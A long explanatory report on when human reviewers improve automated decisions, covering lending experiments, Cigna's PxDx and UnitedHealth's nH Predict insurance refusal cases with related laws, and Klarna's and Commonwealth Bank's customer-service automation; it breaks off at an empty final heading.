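Suppliers who had the slider departed from the machine's recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They cut many customers' credit slightly and raised it a lot for a smaller number, without lending more overall. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more for these suppliers than for the rest, and their customers' debts became less likely to end up with a collection agency.

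Almost all the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones on social media, the machine did just as well without the extra discretion. This suggests that staff helped by supplying facts the machine couldn't find, since a supplier takes a customer's orders, talks to its employees and may visit its premises. One note in the files quotes a customer who promised that "we will eventually pay you guys" because the supplier had been generous with credit from the start. Staff were more likely to write such notes about customers whose credit they moved furthest from the recommendation.

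The set-up probably helped as well. Staff started from a good estimate and only had to correct it. Total lending stayed about the same, so giving one customer more meant giving others less, and staff had to compare customers rather than just be generous. Their own company would also bear the losses.

Where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, discretion made late payment worse. But suppliers with the slider had a 68% larger increase in orders. Staff seem to have accepted more risk to win sales, which the machine did not take into account. An override like that can be good business, but it is weak evidence of whether the customer will pay.

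The results cover only two months, and the researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Credit2B didn't store the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. Costello also sat on the company's advisory board. The final version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reached similar conclusions. Sutherland's *Technology is changing lending* (2021) summarises them as larger declines in late payment and bigger sales orders.

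Banks rarely know a person who applies online as well as a supplier knows a regular customer, but their staff can still find things that a scoring system overlooks. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, gives two examples, a sudden change in income because of parental benefits and property that could secure the loan. A bank could collect both facts for every applicant. If its analysts keep finding the same one, the bank should probably add it to the model, and the analysts will then need to find something else.

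### Half an hour with the applicant

A small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang has tried all three arrangements. Its loan officers decided by themselves until 2020, and an AI decided alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought loan officers back to make the final decision, partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risks by charging more. The company also wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses, whose files were less informative.

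Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who spends about 30 minutes online with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the decision and must write down the reasons. Unlike the reviewers in the Commission's experiment, the officer has his own source of information.

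For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. Loan officers increased profit on average, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. The researchers then looked for what distinguished good decisions from bad ones. The table shows their results in yuan for a loan of 300,000 (the company's clients typically ask for several hundred thousand).

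| What affected the decision | How the researchers recognised it | Associated change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Information the AI lacked | Notes on business prospects, family support, a referral, or the story behind a lawsuit | 600 to 1,400 yuan more |
| Conflicts of interest and weak supervision | Officer and borrower from the same hometown, a remote employee handling the case, or an officer behind his colleagues in approvals | 1,700 to 2,900 yuan less |
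| Distrust of the AI, or tiredness | Requests for figures the AI had already processed, complex cases, peak hours, days around holidays | 700 to 4,300 yuan less |

These are correlations, and some of the labels are debatable. An officer who asks again for figures that the AI has processed may just be careful. The reviewer of the hotel refund needed to make a similar check, because the AI had never fetched the latest statement. In Zhejiang, the AI had usually read the figures correctly, so an officer who went over them again used time in a short interview on the part of the job that the AI does best.

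In July 2024 the company began to count the quality of approved loans explicitly when it evaluated its officers. Afterwards, information that the AI lacked added more to profit. Conflicts of interest did less damage, but distrust and tiredness did more. Perhaps officers who worried about defaults relied more on their own checks, although the data can't confirm that. The data also can't show how many good applicants the officers turned away, because they cover profits only from loans that the company made.

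### When more overrides mean more mistakes

When the machine is already accurate, a reviewer who overrides it often can add more mistakes than she removes. Suppose the machine makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. A cautious reviewer overrides 40 recommendations and is right about 30 of them. He removes 30 mistakes and adds 10, which leaves 30. A suspicious colleague overrides 200 and catches 45 of the 50 mistakes, but she also spoils 155 good recommendations, which leaves 160 mistakes. She catches 90% of the machine's mistakes and he catches 60%, but if every mistake costs the lender the same amount, the lender would be better off with no review than with hers. Under that assumption, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right.

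*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan evaluations. In an interview in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was highly accurate and usually sensible to follow. Human evaluators improved the results by correcting a small number of errors, but decisions got worse when they disagreed with it too often.

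The experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Seeing them didn't make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. Their best overrides came where the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. A hypothetical example is a refusal that listed a rising income and a long record of paying on time as its main factors. According to Lu, these corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad loans, so both applicants and the lender benefited.

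An explanation may only help someone who has other information to check it against. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. The professionals in the Commission's experiment also saw explanations, in the form of the AI's grade for each of an applicant's characteristics. They had only six characteristics to compare with those grades, which may be why the explanations did not help them.

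### Whether to keep the loan officer

If a person adds value only under certain conditions, a lender might do better to let the machine decide alone. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) ran a randomised experiment in car lending, reported in *Rise of the Machines*. Loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those assessed by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. They did particularly badly near cut-offs where their own interests could conflict with the lender's.

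This contradicts the common practice of sending complicated cases to a person. A complex car loan involves many interacting figures, which a machine handles better. The companies in the slider experiment were hard to assess because there were so few figures. A lender that sorts cases by complexity will send its staff many of the cases where they do worst. It would make better use of them by sending the cases that lack information.

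In 2024, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to gain where people alone were better than the AI, and to lose where the AI was better. Those experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The later lending studies are more encouraging. In Zhejiang and in Wang and colleagues' experiment, people improved on strong models, even though the earlier pattern suggests that reviewers would help less as AI got better. Reviewers seem to help when they know something the model doesn't or can see where its reasoning breaks down, and they may be able to do so even if they would be less accurate than the model on their own.

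Newer systems put a language model between the score and the reviewer. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that predicts whether a borrower will default, looks up the lender's policy, queries its database and combines the results for a human to review. The component that assigns questions sent 43 of 45 to the right place. Tiwari tried the combined output on one representative applicant. The tests don't measure whether loan officers make better decisions with the system.

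Tiwari tested the prediction model on 56,311 loans from 2018. His accuracy figures imply that it flagged about 22,000 borrowers as likely to default, of whom about 16,000 repaid, and that it missed about 3,000 who defaulted. A loan officer who refused everyone flagged would turn away nearly three good borrowers for every bad one. The officer's main task would be to find the good borrowers among those flagged, and a fluent written case against each of them could make that harder. Like the notes from a client meeting, the written case could also leave out something important, such as the parental leave that explains a fall in income.

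### Testing the overrides

A lender can test whether its loan officers improve on the machine's decisions by comparing their approvals with random ones. Suppose the machine refuses 1,000 applicants and officers approve 100 of them anyway, of whom 8 default. The lender then approves another 100 of the refused applicants at random. If 20 of those default, the officers can evidently recognise good borrowers among those the machine refused. If 8 default, the officers have probably added nothing, and the machine's cut-off is too strict. With groups this small, a gap of up to about seven percentage points could be due to chance, so a real test would need more loans.

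Lenders need to test refusals separately. When a loan officer wants to turn down an applicant the machine would accept, the lender can make the loan anyway in a random tenth of cases. If those borrowers repay as reliably as everyone else, the officer has been turning away good customers. Such trials cost money, but without them the lender finds only the mistakes its officers make in approving loans.

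Repayment records won't reveal discrimination, because discrimination can make predictions more accurate. In the Commission's experiment, the generic banking model was right 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%. A lender therefore also has to compare how often its staff override the machine for different groups of people with the same score. If loan officers approve 12% of the men whom the machine refuses and 6% of the women, the lender should read the reasons they gave. The lender can check a reason like "Her parental benefit ends in March and she returns to full pay", but "Seems reliable" might reflect either years of experience or favoritism toward someone from the officer's hometown.

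## Insurance claims: doctors who signed refusals in bulk

A health insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a blood test saves money for itself or for the employer that funds the plan, and may never hear about the mistake, whereas a lender that turns away a good borrower loses the profit on the loan. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it as not medically necessary, meaning that the patient's condition did not call for the treatment. At the insurer Cigna, that review took an average of 1.2 seconds, according to a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum.

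### From the billing code to the refusal letter

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing the pain in his bones. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. The letter carried the signature of a medical director, one of the doctors whom Cigna employs to decide claims. ProPublica's reporting and Cigna's own statements give this sequence:

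1. The clinic bills Cigna, using one code for the test and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software looks up the pair in a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that test necessary. Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the software adds the claim to a batch of proposed refusals.
5. A medical director signs the batch electronically. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to do 50.
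6. Cigna sends out the refusal. The patient can appeal, or the clinic can bill again with a different diagnosis code.

Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, they took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims, which would have taken her 40 hours at that pace. If the doctors had spent three minutes on each claim, as the reviewer of the hotel refund did, they would have needed 15,000 hours, or more than 40 doctors working full-time for the two months.

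Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that medical directors saw no patient records, but Cigna's lawyers say in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the doctors saw the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Either way, the doctor had little information that the software lacked. Spending more time on the claim would probably not have helped van Terheyden unless the doctor had used it to request his file.

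### Why the signature had to be quick

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that insurers used to pay many small claims without question because reviewing them cost more than paying. Former executives estimated that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, cost a few hundred dollars.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying for every one. A company presentation estimated that PxDx would refuse 17,800 of these tests a year and save $2.4 million, while creating "a negative customer experience". The saving works out at about $135 per refusal, which is less than an ordinary refusal cost to process. If the law had forced Cigna to review each refusal properly, it might well have gone on paying for the test.

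Paying a claim is not always better than refusing it. Muney said the list was meant to stop unnecessary or even harmful care, and that everyone gains when health care costs less. Cigna says that most vitamin D tests outside its approved diagnoses do not change treatment. But van Terheyden's test changed his treatment, because his doctor then recommended supplements.

Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. Cigna's longer fact sheet makes four main points:

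- The process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests.
- The software approves and pays 94% of the claims it checks.
- The check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.
- Most patients pay nothing extra, because a clinic in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused claim.

Having software pay 94% of claims is a real benefit. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6%, the software paid about 4.7 million claims in the same two months without making anyone wait for a doctor. But the 94% figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct.

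The fact sheet also states that medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims, but Cigna gave them an incentive to work quickly by sending them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed requests for critical care, said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She said that refusing was the way to meet her targets.

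### The case against Cigna

In *Kisting-Leung*, filed in July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors kept that promise by using PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading in March 2025. In his ruling, he disagreed that the plan let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

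Drozd was deciding only whether the case could proceed and made no finding on whether the patients' account was true. He let some of them go ahead with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and competed unfairly. He dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the tests. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, dropped out because Cigna said PxDx had not handled their insurance claims.

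In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It also disputes the 1.2-second figure, although the scheduling report gives no other. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients whose claims Cigna had refused through PxDx, and a final deadline for motions in May 2027. Patients in Connecticut are pursuing a similar case.

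### From a list to a model

PxDx gives the same answer to the same codes every time, and anyone with the list can see why, so it is not AI in the usual sense. If the list leaves out a diagnosis that belongs on it, every patient with that diagnosis gets the same wrong refusal, and one correction fixes the problem for all of them. A panel of doctors could reasonably spend a week checking the list instead of 300,000 results. This is probably the best defence of signing in batches, though the panel still couldn't allow for facts missing from the codes.

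A machine-learning model has no such list to check. Its errors vary from patient to patient, so a doctor who has verified one refusal knows little about the next 49. That makes a batch signature harder to defend for AI than it was for PxDx. But a language model could read the whole patient file, and might have flagged van Terheyden's bone pain. It could also write a plausible, individual reason for each refusal. Fifty such letters would look far more careful than 50 standard ones, even if the doctor again signed them in ten seconds.

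AI also removes the limit on scale, because a language model can draft a refusal for almost any treatment, whereas PxDx worked only for simple tests with clear codes. Doctors would face the same pressure from the monthly scorecards as before.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict is closer to AI. It compares a patient in a nursing facility with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay. Patients and families sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in November 2023, alleging that the companies used the tool in place of doctors to end payment for care. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the US government's health cover for older people.

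UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve a longer stay but may not refuse one. A coordinator who can't establish that the stay is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict's prediction to plan the patient's return home and to help set the dates on which they will review whether the patient still needs to stay.

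Even if all of this is accurate, the software could affect who is refused by influencing how often each patient is reviewed. In an invented example, two equally ill patients each have a 10% chance of losing their cover at every review. Over three weeks, a patient reviewed every seven days has three reviews and a 27% chance of a refusal, while a patient reviewed every three days has seven reviews and a 52% chance. The physician may never see the prediction that helped determine how often he is asked to decide. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the final schedule using their own clinical judgement.

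The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the software, so the increase alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

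The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether anyone designed nH Predict to replace physicians, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid its coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The court's latest ruling, the *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to present their experts.

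The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance. UnitedHealth disputes this theory, and *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) defends it. Under this theory, the plaintiffs might not have to prove that each refusal was medically wrong. The surviving claims in the Cigna case also concern who made the decision more than whether it was right.

### What appeals reveal

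The original complaint against UnitedHealth put nH Predict's error rate at 90% because patients won about nine in ten appeals. That inference is unreliable because so few patients appeal. According to federal data cited by PBS, US insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal.

People who appeal probably have stronger cases, more helpful doctors or larger bills than those who don't, so the success rate of appeals doesn't show how many refusals were wrong overall. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, members appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures that a congressional committee put to the company and ProPublica reported. Out of 1,000 refusals, that means about 200 appeals and 160 reversals. If the 800 refusals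 that weren't appealed were all correct, 16% of the total were wrong. If 30% of those 800 were wrong, the total is 40%.

An appeal may succeed because the patient supplied new records, even if the first reviewer made no mistake. Cigna says its doctors overturn refusals when an appeal brings evidence that the test was necessary. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the refusal was right. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal of van Terheyden's claim because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, but van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer reversed the refusal seven months after the blood test, and Cigna paid.

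### Laws that let only clinicians refuse

California responded with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and lets insurers use software to help approve care but not to "deny, delay, or modify" it on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may decide that care is unnecessary, and must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that a system like PxDx is not an algorithm.

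SB 1120 requires approval for refusals, where the patient could lose something. By contrast, the bank in the refund example reviewed only outgoing payments, which protected the bank but not its customer. The law also makes refusing a claim more expensive than paying it. For small claims, this expense may matter more than the quality of the review. An insurer that has to pay a doctor to read the file before refusing a $135 test may decide to pay for the test.

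Other states have followed with different wording. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. Florida's HB 527, a bill for the 2026 session, proposed that insurers record who refused each claim and the date and time of the decision.

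These laws leave large gaps. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would probably not have protected the patients who are suing UnitedHealth. Federal law also exempts employers' self-funded plans from much state insurance regulation.

California law already assigned these decisions to licensed clinicians before SB 1120, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that older rule. Yet doctors had signed Cigna's refusals. If a rule only requires a clinician to make the decision, an insurer can formally comply by hiring doctors to click through refusals. SB 1120 improves on this by listing what the clinician must consider, but it sets no minimum time and doesn't require insurers to publish how often their refusals turn out to be wrong. Texas's ban on partial use is stricter but hard to apply, because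 it is unclear whether software that picks out the claims a doctor will look at has partly made the refusal.

### Checking that the doctor looked

The insurer can enforce part of SB 1120 in its software by blocking a refusal until the doctor has opened the patient's record and named the fact in it that supports his decision. The patient's own doctor can check and dispute a reason such as "The records show no symptoms of deficiency." For PxDx claims, the insurer would have to request records that the clinic hadn't sent. Much of the cost would come from those requests, since ten minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs only $25.

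Time records are easier, because insurers such as Cigna already keep them. Some regulators advise firms to investigate reviewers who approve nearly everything, and a reviewer's speed deserves the same attention. An experienced doctor may need only a few seconds to see that a chemical peel was cosmetic, but nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, and 50 refusals with almost the same time stamp can't each have had an individual review. A minimum review time would be less useful than a log, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

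Neither measure shows whether the decisions were right. To find out, independent doctors would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. Spending 15 minutes on each of 400 refusals from Cigna's 300,000 would take 100 hours, as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent signing all 300,000. If the reviewers found 60 wrong refusals, or 15%, the true rate would probably be between 11% and 19%. Even the lower figure would mean about 33,000 wrong refusals in two months.

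The insurer could also measure its doctors' catch rate by slipping some claims that it ought to pay into each batch of proposed refusals.

Publishing reversal rates would help patients decide whether to appeal, but the rates can mislead. An insurer could lower its rate by turning down more appeals, just as Cigna turned down van Terheyden's first one. Regulators would need to require insurers to also publish the number of refusals, the share that patients appealed, and separate results for appeals that independent reviewers decided. The random sample is still the better measure, because it doesn't depend on which patients appeal.

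### The name on the letter

Requiring a signature also exposes the person who signs to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes people who take the blame for automated systems they barely control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest human. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over after the autopilot disconnected.

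Cigna's medical directors partly fit this description. Executives chose the tests on the list, and a former official said that the company's lawyers had approved the idea. But the letter van Terheyden received had a doctor's name on it, and he suspected her of carelessness. ProPublica then named her and two colleagues and reported how many claims each had refused. Unlike the pilots, these doctors had months to object, and their licences gave them some standing to do so. It is hard to say how free they were, because if Debby Day's account is right, a doctor at Cigna who slowed down could lose her job.

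The reply to Elish is that patients need somebody to hold to account. SB 1120 requires a refusal sent to a treating doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible, so the two can argue about the patient. Both lawsuits have survived because the insurers promised that people would decide. If the plans had said that software would decide, the plaintiffs would have had much less to sue over. So far the plaintiffs have sued the companies rather than the doctors who signed, so at least the legal costs have fallen on the firms that designed the process.

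A named signatory is therefore worth keeping, provided that the firm is held responsible for the conditions in which she signs. California law partly does this by requiring each health plan's medical director to ensure that the review process complies with the law. If a plan expects one doctor to refuse 60,000 claims in a month, the director should have to explain how the doctor could have considered each patient's history.

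## Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: automation partly reversed

Cigna at least kept a doctor's signature on each refusal. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later lender, handed most of its customer chats to an AI assistant. OpenAI, which supplies the model, says the assistant can also manage refunds and returns. Klarna now promises that any customer who wants to deal with a person can do so. But customers have to decide when to ask, and they may have to realise from the AI's answer alone that something is wrong.

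### Klarna's figures

In 2023 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said he wanted the company to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", and Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year. In February 2024 the company published the first results from its AI assistant, which had been live for a month. FF News reprints them in *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, May 2025) gives newer figures.

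| | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chats that the AI handled | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Time to resolve a case | Under 2 minutes, against 11 before | 2 minutes, against 11 with a person |
| Repeat inquiries | 25% fewer | 25% fewer |
| Customer satisfaction | On par with human agents | Same as human agents |
| Monthly volume | 2.3 million conversations | 1.3 million "errands" |
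| Equivalent staff | 700 | About 800 |

Klarna could count chats, minutes, ratings and repeat inquiries, but it had to estimate how many people would have done the same work. In 2024, 2.3 million conversations of 11 minutes each would have taken about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of 700 agents. A full-time agent works about 160 hours a month, so the estimate makes sense only if each agent would have handled nearly four chats at once, which is possible because human agents do handle several at a time. But the same calculation for May 2025 gives fewer than two chats per agent at once. Chat volume had fallen by almost half while the estimated number of agents had risen, so Klarna had probably changed what it counted or how much work it thought each case involved.

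The savings are also estimates. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million, a figure that presumably depends on how many agents the company thought it could do without.

Even the measured results are hard to interpret because the AI gets the easier questions. Suppose people score 4.6 out of 5 on simple questions and 4.0 on difficult ones. An AI then takes over the simple ones, two-thirds of the total, and scores 4.0. The AI and the remaining staff now score the same, but average satisfaction has fallen from 4.4 to 4.0, and customers with simple questions get worse service than before. The comparison of 2 minutes with 11 has the same weakness if the 11 minutes include difficult cases.

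A better test is whether satisfaction changed across all customers. Klarna said in early 2025 that satisfaction had not dropped after the launch, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Klarna also took the fall in repeat inquiries as a sign that the assistant resolved cases more accurately. That may be true, but repeat inquiries would also fall if more customers gave up on getting help.

The quality figures in the table barely changed in 15 months. In May 2025, a Klarna spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that response times had improved by 82%, which is the same as the drop from 11 minutes to 2. Either the assistant's performance had stayed steady, or Klarna was still quoting figures from its first month.

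### Why Klarna hired people again

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the pursuit of lower costs had gone too far. Cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", he said, and the result was "lower quality" (*Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, The Star, 2025). Klarna would recruit remote workers who could log in when they wanted, somewhat like Uber drivers, and its pilot had two of them.

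Siemiatkowski planned for the new recruits to eventually replace the few thousand human agents whom Klarna employed through outside contractors, though many headlines presented the news as an admission that the AI had failed. Klarna had outsourced more of its work in the same lean years that it turned to AI, so the poor quality he described could have come from cheap human support as well as from the assistant. A week later he told Kantrowitz that the company was giving the AI more work. The assistant could tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for certain services, which it couldn't do at launch. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that apart from the freelance agents, the company was still not replacing employees who left.

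Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, was much harsher. She told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle nuanced questions. She added that Klarna had laid off the people who knew the company best. Neither she nor Siemiatkowski quantified the loss of quality in these interviews. Her criticism is compatible with good average scores, because a few customers with difficult problems can get much worse service without lowering the average much.

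By November 2025 Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. The company spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier. The number of active users grew by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. That drop doesn't confirm the $60 million saving, because many things affect the cost per user and the saving is a comparison with what Klarna would have spent without the AI.

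Klarna has continued to shrink in 2026. Klarna (2026) reported in February that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022, and Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* quotes Siemiatkowski's forecast that it will drop from about 3,000 to under 2,000, mostly because Klarna doesn't replace people who leave. PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption* reports that he has also named "everything customer facing" as an area where AI leads the company to hire more. In November the company announced a second assistant, which handles shopping and bookings for a small group of early users. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* describes how it drafts email replies for the customer to approve.

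Klarna therefore reversed less of its automation than the headlines suggested. It restored the option of talking to a person and began to change who did that job, but in May 2025 the AI still handled two-thirds of chats.

### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, reversed a much smaller decision than Klarna's, but did so more completely. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to talk to callers. Campbell (2025) puts the wider round of cuts at 90 roles in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

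Staff told their union that calls were rising. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* says the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. When the bank would not be open about its call volumes, the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The bank backed down on 21 August, before the next hearing.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If a call centre answers 50,000 calls a week, and demand then grows to 55,000 while a bot takes 2,000, staff answer 53,000. That is 2,000 fewer than they would have answered without the bot, but 3,000 more than before. The bank needed the second comparison to decide how many people to employ. The union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

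Even at face value, 2,000 calls a week look like too few to replace 45 people. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for every call the bot took. If they spent only half their time on the phone, that falls to about 26 minutes a call. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) reported that the bank had said the bot was automating simple queries. If a simple query takes six minutes and staff spend half their time on the phone, the bot was doing the work of about ten people. The bank may have had other reasons to think it needed fewer staff, but it later told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

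The bank apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. The dispute shows how an approval step could weaken without anybody deciding to remove it. Team leaders are the most likely to check other people's work, and they can't do much checking while answering phones. The dispute was about staffing, so it provides little evidence of how well the bot answered callers.

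### When AI drafts and a person answers

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank put AI in direct contact with customers. In the alternative design, the AI suggests an answer and a person decides whether to send it. The best-known study of this design is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed about 5,000 support agents. Their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the study could compare agents who had the assistant with colleagues who did not have it yet.

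*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that in an early version of the study, agents using the software resolved about 14% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained much more than experienced ones. One explanation is that the software passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review covering the same version, adds that customers' sentiment improved and fewer agents quit.

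But these customers were businesses that needed technical help, and they had longer and more complicated conversations than most bank clients do. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers work closer to handling refunds. It reports a four-week randomised experiment in early 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. The 5,940 agents, all in their first year, answered customers about returns, refunds, repairs and deliveries. About half of them got an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Only the agent saw the suggestion, and could send it with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

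Agents with the assistant identified the problem 3.2 seconds faster and finished the chat, which lasted nearly eight minutes, 5.7 seconds sooner. Their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These averages include many chats in which the agent ignored the AI. On a typical day, an agent used its text in about 29% of chats, so the effect of using it was probably three or four times as large, or about 0.15 rating points. The assistant had no measurable effect on whether customers came back with the same problem within three days, which 38% did.

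This design works as an approval step only if agents check the suggestions before sending them. Agents sent about three suggestions unedited for every one they edited, and the unedited share rose steadily during the experiment. Like high approval rates, this could mean that the suggestions were good or that agents had stopped reading them closely.

Customers also contributed less when their agent had the assistant, sending shorter messages, fewer pictures and more replies like "yes, please". Ni and colleagues think this shows that agents were taking the lead and sparing customers effort. It could also mean that agents had less evidence, since a photograph of a broken lamp can correct a diagnosis that a customer has accepted out of politeness. If so, the harm was small, because customers came back no more often than before.

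The best fifth of agents did worse with the assistant, receiving lower customer ratings and seeing more customers return with the same problem. Ni and colleagues found that when top agents used the AI, they spent longer away in other chats and later replied more slowly. Overreliance probably doesn't explain the decline, because these agents distrusted the suggestions, according to a survey, and used them less than their colleagues did. Suggestions may disrupt an agent who works well without them, so a firm should let its best reviewers turn them off.

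### When AI answers and a person takes over

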